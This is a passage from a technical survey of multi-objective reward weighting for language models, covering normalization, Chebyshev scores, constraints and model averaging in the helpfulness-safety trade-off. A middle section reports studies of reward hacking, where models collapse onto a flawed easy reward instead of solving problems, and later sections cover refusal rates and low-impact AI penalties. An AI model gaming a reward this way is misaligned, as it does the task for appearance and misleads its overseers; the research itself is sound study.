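Normalizing rewards within each group can undo the smoothing that a KL penalty provides. Suppose the reference policy is evenly split, each group has two responses, and training applies a KL penalty with β = 0.1 separately from the normalized reward. The model then settles at about 99.9% full answers for every weight above 0.5 and about 0.1% for every weight below it. The best policy for the stated objective would change gradually with the weight, giving 55% full answers at w = 0.51.

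Real groups are usually larger and contain more varied responses, so weights regain some influence, depending on how much each reward varies within a group. If every response is equally safe, the safety reward has no effect on that group, whatever its weight. Conversely, a reward with high variance can dominate the total, which *Decomposer* (2026), a system that turns symbolic music into programs, gives as a reason for normalizing rewards separately.

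Liu and colleagues propose the same remedy. Their method, also called GDPO, normalizes each reward before applying the weights. The order matters because, as *RVPO* (2026) points out, normalization still cancels a weight applied to a yes-or-no reward beforehand.

Liu and colleagues tested whether weights then have their intended effect. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with one reward for correct answers and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. They kept the correctness weight at 1 and set the length weight to 1.0, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. Reducing the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long responses on AIME, a hard mathematics test, by at most 1.3 percentage points under either method. The share clearly rose only when the length weight was 0.25.

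On the scale used here, correctness had a weight of 0.5, 0.57, 0.67 and 0.8. Behavior barely changed across the first three settings, then shifted at 0.8. This resembles the approach to a flip, but the gap between 0.67 and 0.8 is wide enough to contain a gradual change. GDPO showed the same pattern, so normalization can't be the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues say the pattern arises because keeping responses short is much easier than getting them right. In training runs with a smaller model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps while correctness dipped. When they gave the length reward only to correct answers, the share of over-long responses rose steadily as the length weight fell.

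Not dividing by the spread isn't a safe fix. In a tool-calling experiment with five runs per method, the model trained that way never produced the required format, while models trained with GRPO and GDPO did so 76% and 81% of the time.

### Weights that only delay a collapse

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) studies a harder version of the same problem, in which a model can earn an easy secondary reward without doing the task. In one setting, a deliberately flawed check rewarded any negative final answer to a math problem, although only about 5% of correct answers were negative.

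If the two rewards have equal weights, training collapses to the easy response because that is the best policy, not because training failed. Pursuing the easy reward always earns 1, while attempting a correct answer earns 1 only when the attempt succeeds. Li and colleagues prove that in a simple model, GRPO reaches the best policy from any starting point.

With weights of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on the negative sign, trying to solve the problem gets a higher average reward than just producing the negative sign if it succeeds more than one time in nine. But on a hard prompt, a group may contain no correct responses. The only rewards are then 0 and 0.1, and normalizing them within the group cancels the 0.1 weight.

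The experiment fits this account. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the reward for a negative sign. A smaller weight delayed the collapse, but every run ended with nearly 100% of answers negative and at most 3% correct, compared with 31% correct when correctness was the only reward. Stopping training early would therefore have made a weight seem safe. Li and colleagues didn't repeat these unequal weights without normalization, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of normalization.

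The 0.9 and 0.1 weights worked on the larger Qwen3-4B, which solved 61.6% of problems in at least one of four attempts, close to the 63.4% it reached when trained on correctness alone. The same weights failed on both models when the secondary reward was for brevity.

### Jumps that appear as models grow

An older study, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), found abrupt changes with the reward held fixed. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained policies of different sizes on flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, an epidemic, glucose control and a video game, then measured their performance on the intended rewards. In four of nine cases, that performance dropped sharply once the policy passed a certain size.

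In their best-known example, a car has to merge onto a highway. The reward was average speed, but the goal was short journeys. Small policies merged the car, which slowed other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped it on the ramp, which kept highway traffic fast but left the car's passengers stuck.

However, that reward measured the wrong thing, so it isn't an example of bad weights. Four of the nine rewards had the right components but the wrong weights, and in this small sample only one of those four, which penalized lane changes too little, produced a jump. Pan and colleagues also varied training time in the video game, using a reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement. As training got longer, performance on the intended reward first improved and then got worse.

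A larger model can be more or less likely to exploit a reward loophole. In the traffic simulation, larger policies found a loophole that smaller ones missed. Qwen3-1.7B, however, learned to exploit a loophole that Qwen3-4B did not, perhaps because the 4B model could earn the correctness reward more often. A flip threshold measured on a small model may therefore not apply to a larger one.

### Telling the causes apart

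Some checks need no new training. After a sweep, a developer can score every trained model under every set of weights. In the level-of-detail example, a run at w = 0.6 that starts at d = 0.2 ends in refusals and scores 0.4, while a model from elsewhere in the sweep that gives full answers would score 0.6. Training therefore failed to find the best policy, since a better one was attainable. To check the effect of normalization, the developer can sample groups of responses from one model and calculate their normalized rewards at two different weights. If the rewards barely differ, switching between those weights will barely change training.

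Three further tests require more runs:

| Cause of the jump | Several seeds near the jump | Longer training | Sweeping the weight up, then down |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best policy flips | Runs mostly agree | The jump stays where it is | Both directions jump at the same weight |
| Training is unfinished | Runs mostly agree | The jump moves | The jumps are apart but move closer with more steps |
| Training gets trapped | Runs may split between two behaviors | The jump stays where it is | The jumps stay apart |

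Averaging over seeds can hide a split between runs. Lu and Jiang report that at COVER's strongest setting, three runs of Qwen2.5-7B had a mean accuracy of 0.160 at step 210, with a standard deviation of 0.277. That is possible only if two runs were at about zero and the third was at about 0.48. All three had earlier peaked near 0.65.

Three seeds are often too few. If each behavior is equally likely, three runs will all agree a quarter of the time, and five runs about 6% of the time. Changing a language model's seed usually changes only the data order and the sampled responses, so the developer should also vary the starting model, for instance by using versions that refuse more or less often. A split between runs very close to the flip threshold is weaker evidence of trapping, because the two behaviors score almost equally there.

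In experiments by Li and colleagues, some weights only delayed a collapse, and longer training would have shown which ones. Longer training can also reveal a recovery. The three Qwen2.5-7B models averaged 0.401 by the end of the full runs, so at least one that had been near zero had improved. But no fixed number of extra steps is always enough. In one of Li and colleagues' calculations, a policy that started with 1% of its responses aimed at the easy reward took a million steps to reach 99%.

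In the two-way sweep, the developer trains at a low weight, starts each subsequent run from the previous model, and continues to the top of the range before coming back down. In the level-of-detail example, the system keeps refusing on the way up until w passes 0.7, then keeps giving full answers on the way down until w falls below 0.3. Between those weights, its behavior depends on whether w is rising or falling. If training always found the best policy, the system would switch at 0.5 in both directions.

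The reference policy should remain the original model throughout. If the developer replaces it at every step, the KL penalty will keep each model close to the previous one and create a gap between the two jumps. A loss of variety in the model's responses can also create a gap. If only one response in a million is a refusal by the top of the sweep, a group of eight sampled responses will almost never include one, so training has no refusals to reinforce on the way down. Adding some examples of the missing behavior and repeating the downward sweep would show whether the loss of variety was the cause.

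## Which training methods reach the compromises a weighted sum skips?

A weighted sum never selects the partial answer at (0.4, 0.4), but Chebyshev scores, minimum requirements and products of rewards can each make it the best choice, as long as training applies them to each response individually. If training applies them to average scores, they produce a mixture of full answers and refusals instead. Averaging the parameters of separately trained models takes little compute and allows movement between the extremes, but it is not guaranteed to reach the partial answer. The figures for the running example below come from its invented scores, not published results.

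### Scoring the largest shortfall

Chebyshev scalarization, which did somewhat better than the weighted sum in Deep Sea Treasure, scores an outcome by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point, the best value a designer hopes for on each objective:

C = max[w(z₁ − h), (1 − w)(z₂ − s)]

Here h and s are helpfulness and safety, z₁ and z₂ are their ideal values, and a lower C is better. With an ideal point of (1, 1), the three answers score as follows.

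| w | Full answer | Refusal | Partial (0.4, 0.4) | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.42 | refusal |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.36 | partial |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | partial |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.36 | partial |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.42 | full |

The partial answer wins for every w between 0.375 and 0.625. Only the worse of the two shortfalls counts, so a full answer's perfect helpfulness can't make up for its lack of safety. Behavior still jumps at each end of the range, but the range covers a quarter of the possible weights, so a developer can aim for it.

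Chebyshev scoring produces partial answers only if training scores each response separately. If training instead averages helpfulness and safety across responses first, and the model gives full answers with probability p and otherwise refuses, the two weighted shortfalls are w(1 − p) and (1 − w)p. The larger shortfall is smallest when p = w. At w = 0.5, an even mix of full answers and refusals has a larger shortfall of 0.25, which is better than the partial answer's 0.30. Scoring averages therefore removes the abrupt flip, because p changes gradually with w, but every user still gets either a full answer or a refusal.

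The result also depends on the ideal point. If a developer wrongly believed a helpfulness of 1.5 was possible, the partial answer would win only for helpfulness weights between about 0.29 and 0.48, and equal weights would select the full answer.

*Smooth* Chebyshev scalarization replaces the maximum, which has a kink wherever the worst objective changes, with a curve that is easier to optimize. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a version to maximize:

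−μ log Σ exp[wᵢ(zᵢ − rᵢ)/μ]

The sum runs over the objectives, rᵢ is the reward on objective i, and μ sets the amount of smoothing. The formula approaches the ordinary Chebyshev score as μ approaches zero and the weighted sum as μ grows, so too much smoothing makes training skip compromises again. In the running example with equal weights, the partial answer wins only if μ is below about 0.6.

The same paper avoids guessing the ideal point by rescaling each reward to run from 0 to 1 and fixing the ideal at a value above 1. But the rescaling uses the lowest and highest returns seen so far in training, so the ideal point still moves whenever the system reaches a new low or high.

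### Chebyshev scores in training

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphAllocBench*, tested a smooth Chebyshev score on invented city-planning problems about allocating limited resources among competing demands. They used PPO to train one network that takes the weights as an input, so a user can change the trade-off without retraining. They set the ideal point to the best reward found so far. They also tried ordinary Chebyshev scores and another alternative to the weighted sum, and found the smooth version the most robust on strongly non-convex fronts.

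The method reached essentially all of the ideal hypervolume on a problem with a smooth, convex front, but only 28% and 30% on the two hardest non-convex problems. Three rival methods did worse on both, reaching between 1% and 21%. The 28% is an average over five runs with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points, so the ranking on that problem is uncertain.

Jiang and colleagues give two reasons for the failures. First, some objectives gave no reward until production passed a threshold, and the system often used resources on them without reaching it. Second, the best allocations for neighboring weights could be very different, and a network that takes weights as a smooth input has trouble producing such jumps. Both problems can occur even when a Chebyshev score makes a compromise the best outcome, because training still has to find it.

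*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues, 2026) tested several non-linear ways of combining objectives inside PPO and found all of them unstable. PPO limits how far each update can move an action's probability, and a developer sets that limit assuming that the training signal is proportional to how much better the action was than expected. A non-linear combination changes the relative weight of the objectives from one batch to the next, so the same limit is too loose for some updates and too tight for others.

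One of their variants used a logarithm of exponentials, like the smooth Chebyshev score. It behaved like a weighted sum at low curvature and put nearly all of the update on one objective at high curvature, and they found no setting in between that worked across environments. Another variant gave more weight to an objective the closer it was to its worst value, which turned small errors in the estimates into large swings in the weights. They report no numbers for these trials and didn't test a Chebyshev score by name. They suggest Chebyshev scores as future work because their own method keeps a weighted sum and, they say, would find only the extremes of Deep Sea Treasure.

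The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because they apply the non-linearity at different points. Jiang and colleagues computed the non-linear score first and gave PPO an ordinary reward. Ambadkar and colleagues put the non-linearity inside PPO, after it had processed each objective. Developers can use the first approach for a language model that gets one set of scores per response, and this avoids the mismatch with PPO's limit. It may still fail for other reasons, as it did in Lu and Jiang's comparison, where training with a smooth Chebyshev score ended in one-token responses. A developer may also gain nothing where the front has no important gaps. In the second of Shah and Jeewa's two experiments, for example, the weighted sum did better than the Chebyshev score.

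### Requiring a minimum

A developer may find it easier to say "as helpful as possible, with safety of at least 0.4" than to choose a weight. The usual way to train for this is to maximize

H + λ(S − 0.4)

where H and S are average helpfulness and average safety. The multiplier λ is a weight that the algorithm raises while S is below 0.4 and lowers while S is above it. At any moment the model is therefore training on a weighted sum with w = 1/(1 + λ).

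In the running example, the partial answer exactly meets the safety requirement of 0.4 and has a helpfulness of 0.4. But a model that gives full answers 60% of the time and refuses 40% of the time also has an average safety of 0.4, and its average helpfulness is 0.6. That mixture is the best solution to the constrained problem, even though it contains no partial answers and its full answers have no safety.

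To get the partial answer, the developer has to impose the requirement on every response, for instance by giving no reward to any response with a safety score below 0.4. That rules out the full answer, so the model gives the partial answer, which is more helpful than the refusal. This rule also creates a new threshold. If the developer raised the requirement from 0.40 to 0.41, the partial answer would fail and the model would refuse every time. If the requirement applied to the average safety score instead, the same change would only reduce the share of full answers from 60% to 59%.

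### Why the multiplier swings

Even the 60–40 mixture is hard to reach because a multiplier, like a fixed weight, can't single out a mixture. The best policy flips from full answers to refusals as λ passes 1. The table shows an algorithm that finds the best policy at each step, then changes λ by 0.1 × (0.4 − S).

| Update | Multiplier λ | Best policy | Average safety | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
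| 1 | 0.95 | full | 0 | +0.04 |
| 2 | 0.99 | full | 0 | +0.04 |
| 3 | 1.03 | refusal | 1 | −0.06 |
| 4 | 0.97 | full | 0 | +0.04 |
| 5 | 1.01 | refusal | 1 | −0.06 |
| 6 | 0.95 | full | 0 | +0.04 |

The sixth update repeats the first, so the cycle never ends. In each cycle the model gives full answers for three updates and refuses for two. That is exactly the right mixture when averaged over training, but whenever the developer stops, the final model is one of the extremes. A smaller step keeps λ closer to 1, but training still ends at an extreme.

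Moskovitz and colleagues explain that standard algorithms of this kind guarantee only that the average of all the policies during training approaches the solution, not that the last policy does. For a small problem, a developer could store the policies and average them. But averaging the parameters of neural networks from different points in training doesn't average their behavior, and when Moskovitz and colleagues tried it on a toy problem, it didn't converge.

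A KL penalty can stop the cycle. If the reference policy is evenly split between full answers and refusals, the log-odds of a full answer are (1 − λ)/β, so at β = 0.1 a multiplier of about 0.96 gives only the 60–40 mixture. Whether the updates settle there depends on the step size. Near the solution, a small increase in λ raises average safety by 0.24/β times that increase, so the updates overshoot by growing amounts if the step size is above about 8β. A weak penalty therefore makes the multiplier hard to control, as well as making the flip steep. A step size of 0.1 is well within the limit at β = 0.1 but more than ten times too large at β = 0.001.

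### Damping the swings

An old remedy adds a different penalty. In *Constrained Differential Optimization* (1987), John Platt and Alan Barr compared the changing parameters and multiplier to a physical system that oscillates, and added a term that acts like friction. In the running example, their modified method would maximize

H + λ(S − 0.4) − (c/2)(S − 0.4)²

The squared term is zero at the solution, so it leaves the solution unchanged, but it makes the score curved. The best share of full answers is now 0.6 + (1 − λ)/c, when this is between 0 and 1. With c = 1, a multiplier of 0.95 gives 65% full answers instead of 100%. Each update like those in the table closes a tenth of the remaining gap between λ and 1, so the model settles at 60% full answers. Because the penalty applies to average safety, it stabilizes the mixture but does not favor the partial answer.

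ReLOAD, the algorithm Moskovitz and colleagues propose, anticipates changes instead. Where the standard algorithm uses the current gradient (the direction of improvement), ReLOAD uses twice the current gradient minus the previous one. It therefore updates the multiplier λ using a projection of average safety rather than its current value. If safety has just risen from 0.2 to 0.3, the projection is 0.4, so λ stops rising even though the requirement isn't yet met. The standard algorithm would keep raising λ and overshoot.

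The policy's update needs the same change. Moskovitz and colleagues prove that correcting only one side isn't enough for some problems of this type. In their example, one player changes x to lower xy while the other changes y to raise it. Ordinary updates spiral away from the solution at (0, 0), correcting one player's updates makes them circle it, and correcting both players' updates makes them reach it. They prove that ReLOAD's final policy converges when the algorithm works directly with how often the policy takes each action in each state, but they have no such proof for neural networks.

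The experiments with neural networks are still encouraging. In a game of catching falling balls, the paddle could spend only a limited time on the left side. The standard algorithm alternated between catching balls while lingering on the left and ignoring balls that fell there. ReLOAD waited on the right until the last moment, then moved left to catch the ball. On five simulated-robot tasks, chosen because standard training oscillates on them, ReLOAD ended with a higher score than every alternative, including training with the multiplier fixed at the average of its final values in earlier runs.

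One of those robots was the height-limited walker described earlier, which alternated between walking normally and lying on the ground. With ReLOAD, it learned to walk on its knees. Kneeling is a graded behavior, like the partial answer, and it emerged under a requirement on the average. It presumably covers more ground than switching between walking and lying down, so it is more like the better partial answer at (0.6, 0.6) than the weaker one.

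Moskovitz and colleagues also found that an established set of test problems used requirements so extreme that oscillation isn't a risk. A constrained method can therefore do well on a standard test without being able to maintain a compromise.

*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) also applies constrained training to preference data for language models. Its method, MOPO, maximizes one objective while keeping the others above thresholds that the developer can adjust. Each training round uses an exact formula for its update, and Agnihotri reports that the method scales to models with billions of parameters and isn't sensitive to its settings. The tests include an assistant task and a summarization task. MOPO also keeps the model close to a reference policy, which should help keep a mixture of behaviors stable. If the thresholds apply to average rewards, as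 they usually do in constrained training, MOPO could meet them by mixing full answers with refusals, which would show up only in individual responses.

### Multiplying the scores

Multiplying helpfulness by safety gives the partial answer 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, while the full answer and the refusal each score 0. The product has no weight to vary, so behavior can't flip at a particular weight. Multiplying either score by a constant doesn't change the ranking, so the partial answer still ranks first if helpfulness runs from 0 to 10. With a KL penalty at β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives all three answers equally often, the best policy gives the partial answer 71% of the time, compared with 15.5% for an equally weighted sum.

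*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) compared the product of quality and variety rewards with their sum. The product did better on one of three tests and about the same on the other two. The paper's main reason for using the product was that it needs no weights or matching of scales. The experiment didn't look for compromises that the sum skips, so it supports the product's convenience more than its ability to find them.

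The product still has thresholds, but they depend on the scores. A refusal that points the user to something useful might score 0.2 for helpfulness. With a perfect safety score, its product is also 0.2, which is higher than the weaker partial answer's. A full answer wins if its safety score rises above 0.16. An error of a few hundredths in either score could change which answer the model learns to give.

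Multiplying rewards can also cause trouble, because a zero in one category cancels the whole reward. *SCOPE-RL* (2026), which rewards useful steps in a model's reasoning, avoids this by multiplying by factors that can get small but never reach zero. A developer may well want a severe safety violation to cancel everything else. But if a model gives only full answers and bare refusals, every sampled response in the running example scores 0, and training has nothing to reinforce. Even when partial answers make up 1% of responses, a group of eight samples contains one only about 8% of the time. The model needs some other way to learn to give partial answers before the product can make them common.

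### What safe-completion training changed

OpenAI's safe-completion training uses this product and also provides the missing starting behavior. According to Yuan and colleagues, a supervised stage before reinforcement learning teaches the model to give direct answers, safe-completions and refusals. The helpfulness score counts both doing what the user asked and helping in another way, such as explaining a refusal and suggesting something safe. An informative refusal therefore doesn't score 0, unlike the refusal in the running example.

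Yuan and colleagues ran a controlled comparison between two models similar to o4-mini, with the same architecture and training recipe except that one had the older refusal training and the other had safe-completion training. They also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. Each model answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, four times per prompt. A reasoning model judged whether each response was safe and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4.

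In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made the model safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's purpose is unclear, and left it about equally safe on harmless and malicious ones. Helpfulness rose slightly on harmless and dual-use prompts and by more than a point on malicious ones. In the released pair, GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and by 10 on malicious ones, and it was more helpful on all three kinds of prompt.

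Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior:

| Comparison | Training | Judged safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | Refusal | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair | Safe-completion | 90% | 53% |
| Released models | o3 (refusal) | 85% | 32% |
| Released models | GPT-5 (safe-completion) | 90% | 56% |

The remaining failures were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled pair, safety on these prompts was equal and helpfulness was about half a point higher.

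These results are good for the approach as a whole, but they don't show how much the product contributed. The supervised examples changed along with the reward. OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behavior. The new test was whether a response would materially help someone do harm, so general information that models used to refuse became acceptable. The controlled comparison tested the new approach as a whole. Its baseline rewarded the model for correctly refusing or complying, so the experiment didn't compare a product with a weighted sum.

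The ratings also don't show how many responses were partial answers. A bare refusal gets a 1 for helpfulness, a refusal with safety information gets a 2, and a partial answer or a useful alternative gets a 3. A one-point gain on malicious prompts could come entirely from better refusals, which most people would probably want there.

Outside tests suggest that partial answers remain uncommon in some settings. *DUAL-Bench* (2025), which tests models that process images and text, found that the GPT-5 family had the highest rate of safe completions, averaging only 7.9%. The smallest version, GPT-5-Nano, reached 12.9% but was also the least stable when the inputs changed slightly. Most models still chose between complying and refusing.

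*RefusalBench* (2026) sorted responses to biology research prompts by how far they complied. On the dual-use prompts, two OpenAI models behaved very differently:

| Model | Full answer | Partial answer | Direct refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.1% | 6.8% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 32.8% | 21.3% | 27.2% |

Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus refused all of these prompts. Developers may have deliberately set stricter rules for biology, so a high refusal rate doesn't mean that training failed to find a compromise. Counting partial answers, on the other hand, can overstate how often training found one. Among models that gave many partial answers and refused less than half the time, only 32.4% of the partial answers had a safety-related reason. The rest may have been incomplete for other reasons, such as lack of knowledge.

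### Averaging trained models

*Rewarded soups*, which Ramé, Couairon and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains one copy of a model on each reward and then averages the copies' parameters:

θ = wθ₁ + (1 − w)θ₂

Here θ₁ stands for all the parameters of the copy trained on helpfulness, and θ₂ for those of the copy trained on safety. The copies have to start from the same pretrained model, because parameters from unrelated networks don't correspond to each other. The main advantage is that two training runs give a model for every w, so a developer can try hundreds of values of w without training again.

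In a simple case, the model has one adjustable parameter per answer, which sets the log of that answer's probability before rescaling, and both copies are trained with the same KL penalty. Training on helpfulness adds h/β to each parameter and training on safety adds s/β, so averaging the copies adds [wh + (1 − w)s]/β, which produces the best policy for the weighted sum. With β = 0.1, equal weights and equal starting probabilities, the averaged model gives 42% full answers, 42% refusals and 16% partial answers. At smaller β it flips at w = 0.5, like a model trained on the weighted sum.

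In a real network each parameter affects many responses, so an averaged model might write something between a full answer and a refusal. But the method doesn't favor a good partial answer over a muddled one, and the averaged model could be worse than either copy.

In early work, Ramé and colleagues found that averaged models came close to the trade-off curves of models trained on weighted sums, in tasks that included summarizing text and captioning images. This supports averaging as a substitute for a sweep that takes less compute, but it doesn't show that averaging finds compromises a weighted sum would miss.

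*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that merging models' parameters can fall short of the best policy even in simple settings. The paper instead combines the models' predictions for each token, which earned 12.8% more reward overall than merging parameters when three objectives were weighted equally. This method still optimizes the weighted sum, so it should have the same abrupt flips.

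Two newer papers propose alternatives to a single training run on summed rewards. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) assumes the developer knows the weights before training, so the developer can't choose them afterwards. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* proposes using separate policies because summed rewards can pull a single policy in conflicting directions. Avoiding that conflict should make training more effective, but whether it changes which compromises are reachable depends on how the policies are recombined.

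### Graded responses and graded averages

Whether a method produces graded responses depends less on its formula than on where training applies it. In the running example, the best policies are:

| Rule | Applied to each response | Applied to average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev score, w = 0.5 | partial answer | 50% full answers, 50% refusals |
| Safety of at least 0.4 | partial answer | 60% full answers, 40% refusals |
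| Helpfulness × safety | partial answer | 50% full answers, 50% refusals |

Constrained training with a multiplier normally works on averages, so by itself it guarantees only a graded average, which ReLOAD and damping stabilize. Individual responses can still be graded, as with the kneeling robot, when graded responses score better than a mixture. Chebyshev scores and products give graded responses if training computes them for each response and the model already produces some partial answers to reinforce. Averaging parameters guarantees neither a graded average nor graded responses, although in simple cases it gives the same graded average as a weighted sum with a KL penalty.

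## How should weights be chosen when a small change may flip behavior?

A developer can decide what one outcome is worth in terms of another, use that to set a weight, and then train models at nearby weights to check that the chosen weight isn't close to a threshold where behavior flips. Evenly spaced weights are a poor way to look for thresholds, because most of them may fall where nothing changes. Starting with a heavy safety penalty and relaxing it works only if some acceptable and useful behavior is best over a wide enough range of weights. Most of the evidence for these measures comes from small problems, and only one test used a language model.

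### Evenly spaced weights, unevenly spaced models

Take the running example with two answers, a reference policy that splits evenly between them, and a KL penalty with β = 0.1. Weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 give full answers 0%, 0.7%, 50%, 99.3% and 100% of the time. Four of the five models are nearly identical to one of the extremes. If the reference policy gave full answers 90% of the time, the same grid would jump from 6% at w = 0.25 to 90% at w = 0.5, with no model in between. (All figures for the running example are again calculated from its invented scores.)

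*SURF* proposes spacing the models' outcomes evenly instead of their weights. Its speed formula shows where behavior moves fastest, but using the formula requires the best policy at every weight, which a developer doesn't have. The procedure therefore alternates between training and estimating:

1. Start with evenly spaced weights and train a model at each one for a short time.
2. Plot the models' average scores and measure the straight-line distance between each pair of neighbors.
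3. Add up the distances to estimate how far along the trade-off curve each weight gets, and join these estimates with a smooth rising curve.
4. Blend the result with the previous estimate, so that noisy scores don't move the weights too far. The game experiments gave the new estimate a share of 30%.
5. Pick new weights that should divide the trade-off curve into equal lengths, continue training each model from where it stopped, and repeat.

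The table applies a simplified version to the example, with fully trained models, straight lines in step 3 and no blending.

| Round | Weights | Full answers | Largest gap ÷ smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0, 0.7%, 50%, 99.3%, 100% | 74 |
| 1 | 0, 0.373, 0.5, 0.627, 1 | 0, 7.4%, 50%, 92.6%, 100% | 5.8 |
| 2 | 0, 0.426, 0.5, 0.574, 1 | 0, 18.5%, 50%, 81.5%, 100% | 1.7 |
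| 3 | 0, 0.441, 0.5, 0.559, 1 | 0, 23.6%, 50%, 76.4%, 100% | 1.1 |

*SURF* also reports the ratio of the largest gap to the smallest. On Deep Sea Treasure with a KL penalty, 16 evenly spaced weights gave a ratio of 17.16, and many of the resulting policies followed almost the same route. The procedure reduced the ratio to 1.45 and more than doubled the hypervolume. On Fishwood, where an agent divides its time between fishing and collecting wood, evenly spaced weights already worked well. The ratio fell only from 1.75 to 1.12, and the hypervolume didn't improve.

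A low ratio doesn't guarantee good models. On Deep Sea Treasure, averaging the parameters of the two extreme models gave the most even spacing, with a ratio of 1.04, but the averaged models fell short of the Pareto front.

The language-model test trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts, using one reward model for summary quality and another for factual accuracy. Each method trained six models, and each model got 12 passes of reinforcement learning after a shared warm-up at equal weights. The comparison runs used fixed weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The adaptive runs started from the comparison models after the fifth pass and adjusted the four middle weights after each of the remaining seven passes.

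The gap ratio fell from 5.89 to 2.93, but the standard deviation of the second figure was 5.35. *SURF* attributes this large spread to test batches of only 64 prompts, where one unusually short gap can make the ratio very large. The standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean is a steadier measure. It fell from 0.65 to 0.30, so the procedure probably spaced the models more evenly, with no extra training per model. Hypervolume rose by 7%, which is less than the variation between batches. Averaging the parameters of the extreme models did badly in this test, with a gap ratio of 161 and a fifth of the even grid's hypervolume.

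### What happens at a real gap

Without a KL penalty, the two-answer example has no intermediate policy. Six evenly spaced weights give three models that refuse and three that answer in full, with the entire change in behavior between w = 0.4 and w = 0.6. The simplified procedure would move the four middle weights to 0.44, 0.48, 0.52 and 0.56, then to 0.488, 0.496, 0.504 and 0.512. Each round makes the interval around the threshold five times narrower, but the behavioral difference across it does not shrink.

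The procedure can locate a flip precisely, but it can't produce a compromise that the weighted sum never selects. It also helps distinguish a flip from a steep slope, because on a steep slope, training at more closely spaced weights would begin to produce models with intermediate behavior. This works only if training is reliable, since two runs on the same side of the threshold may still end up at different extremes.

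The developer has to change the scoring rule to reach the missing compromises. *SURF* tested this on two non-convex fronts with known formulas. With 16 weights, a weighted sum found only the two endpoints of each front, while Chebyshev scores found 16 different points. Adjusting the Chebyshev weights then lowered the gap ratios from 1.66 and 1.86 to 1.00. The paper leaves fronts made of separate pieces to future work and suggests measuring distance within each piece.

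Evenly spaced averages can still hide flips on individual prompts. The spacing also depends on the reward scales. If helpfulness runs from 0 to 100 and safety from 0 to 1, differences in safety barely affect the distances, so safety could reverse completely between two neighboring models.

*SURFACE* (Jiang, Sattigeri and Chen, 2026) extends the approach to more than two objectives and lets a developer ask for more models in the part of the front that matters most. In the paper's theory, the remaining error with M objectives and N models shrinks as N to the power −2/(M − 1). Halving the error takes about 1.4 times as many models with two objectives, but four times as many with five. The theory also assumes that the best outcome moves smoothly with the weights, which rules out jumps.

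### Starting cautious and relaxing the penalty

A developer worried about harmful answers could start with so much weight on safety that the system always refuses, then reduce that weight until the system becomes useful. In the running example with the weaker partial answer, the system would go straight from refusing to giving full answers, so the first useful behavior is also the least safe. With the better partial answer, the developer could stop just above w = 0.4.

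Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, discussed this approach for a powerful AI that maximizes u − μR, where u measures success at a task, R measures the AI's impact on the world and μ is the penalty coefficient. The developer starts with μ so large that the AI does nothing, then lowers it until u begins to rise. They thought this unsafe because the developer might take a million harmless steps and then skip the safe range entirely on the next one, making the AI dangerous. They also doubted that a safe range always exists, because even the news that the AI had acted could affect economic policy or later AI development.

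*How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* (TurnTrout, 2020) works out when relaxing a penalty is safe. The agent maximizes utility minus impact/R, where R here is an allowance, so raising R weakens the penalty. Suppose a reasonable plan is best by the time R reaches R₁. The choice is "α-buffered" if no catastrophic plan can be best until R reaches at least (1 + α)R₁. A developer who starts with a low enough R and raises it by a factor of less than 1 + α at each step can't skip the reasonable plans.

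The running example fits this scheme if impact means safety lost compared with a refusal. The better partial answer gains 0.6 in helpfulness and loses 0.4 in safety, so it overtakes the refusal at R = 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. The full answer gains another 0.4 and loses another 0.6, so it takes over at R = 1.5. The second threshold is 2.25 times the first, so changing R in 20% steps would not miss the range where the partial answer wins. If the partial answer scored 0.51 on both objectives, that range would be only 8% wide, and a 20% step could miss it. The weaker partial answer never wins, because it would overtake the refusal only at R = 1.5, and the full answer already does so at R = 1.

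A developer can establish a buffer without listing every plan. Suppose utility runs from 0 to 1, every catastrophe has at least ten times the impact of any reasonable plan, and the best and worst reasonable plans differ in utility by at least 0.3. Then catastrophes need an allowance at least 10 × 0.3 = 3 times as large as reasonable plans need. But this guarantee depends on measuring impact correctly. If a safety scorer misses the danger in a full answer, that answer has almost no measured impact and may be selected while the allowance is still small.

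The starting allowance matters too. TurnTrout points out that a buffer is relative, so a developer who starts at R = 1 may already be past it. TurnTrout suggests starting with the impact of making one paperclip and raising the allowance by that amount.

### Coefficient sweeps for side-effect penalties

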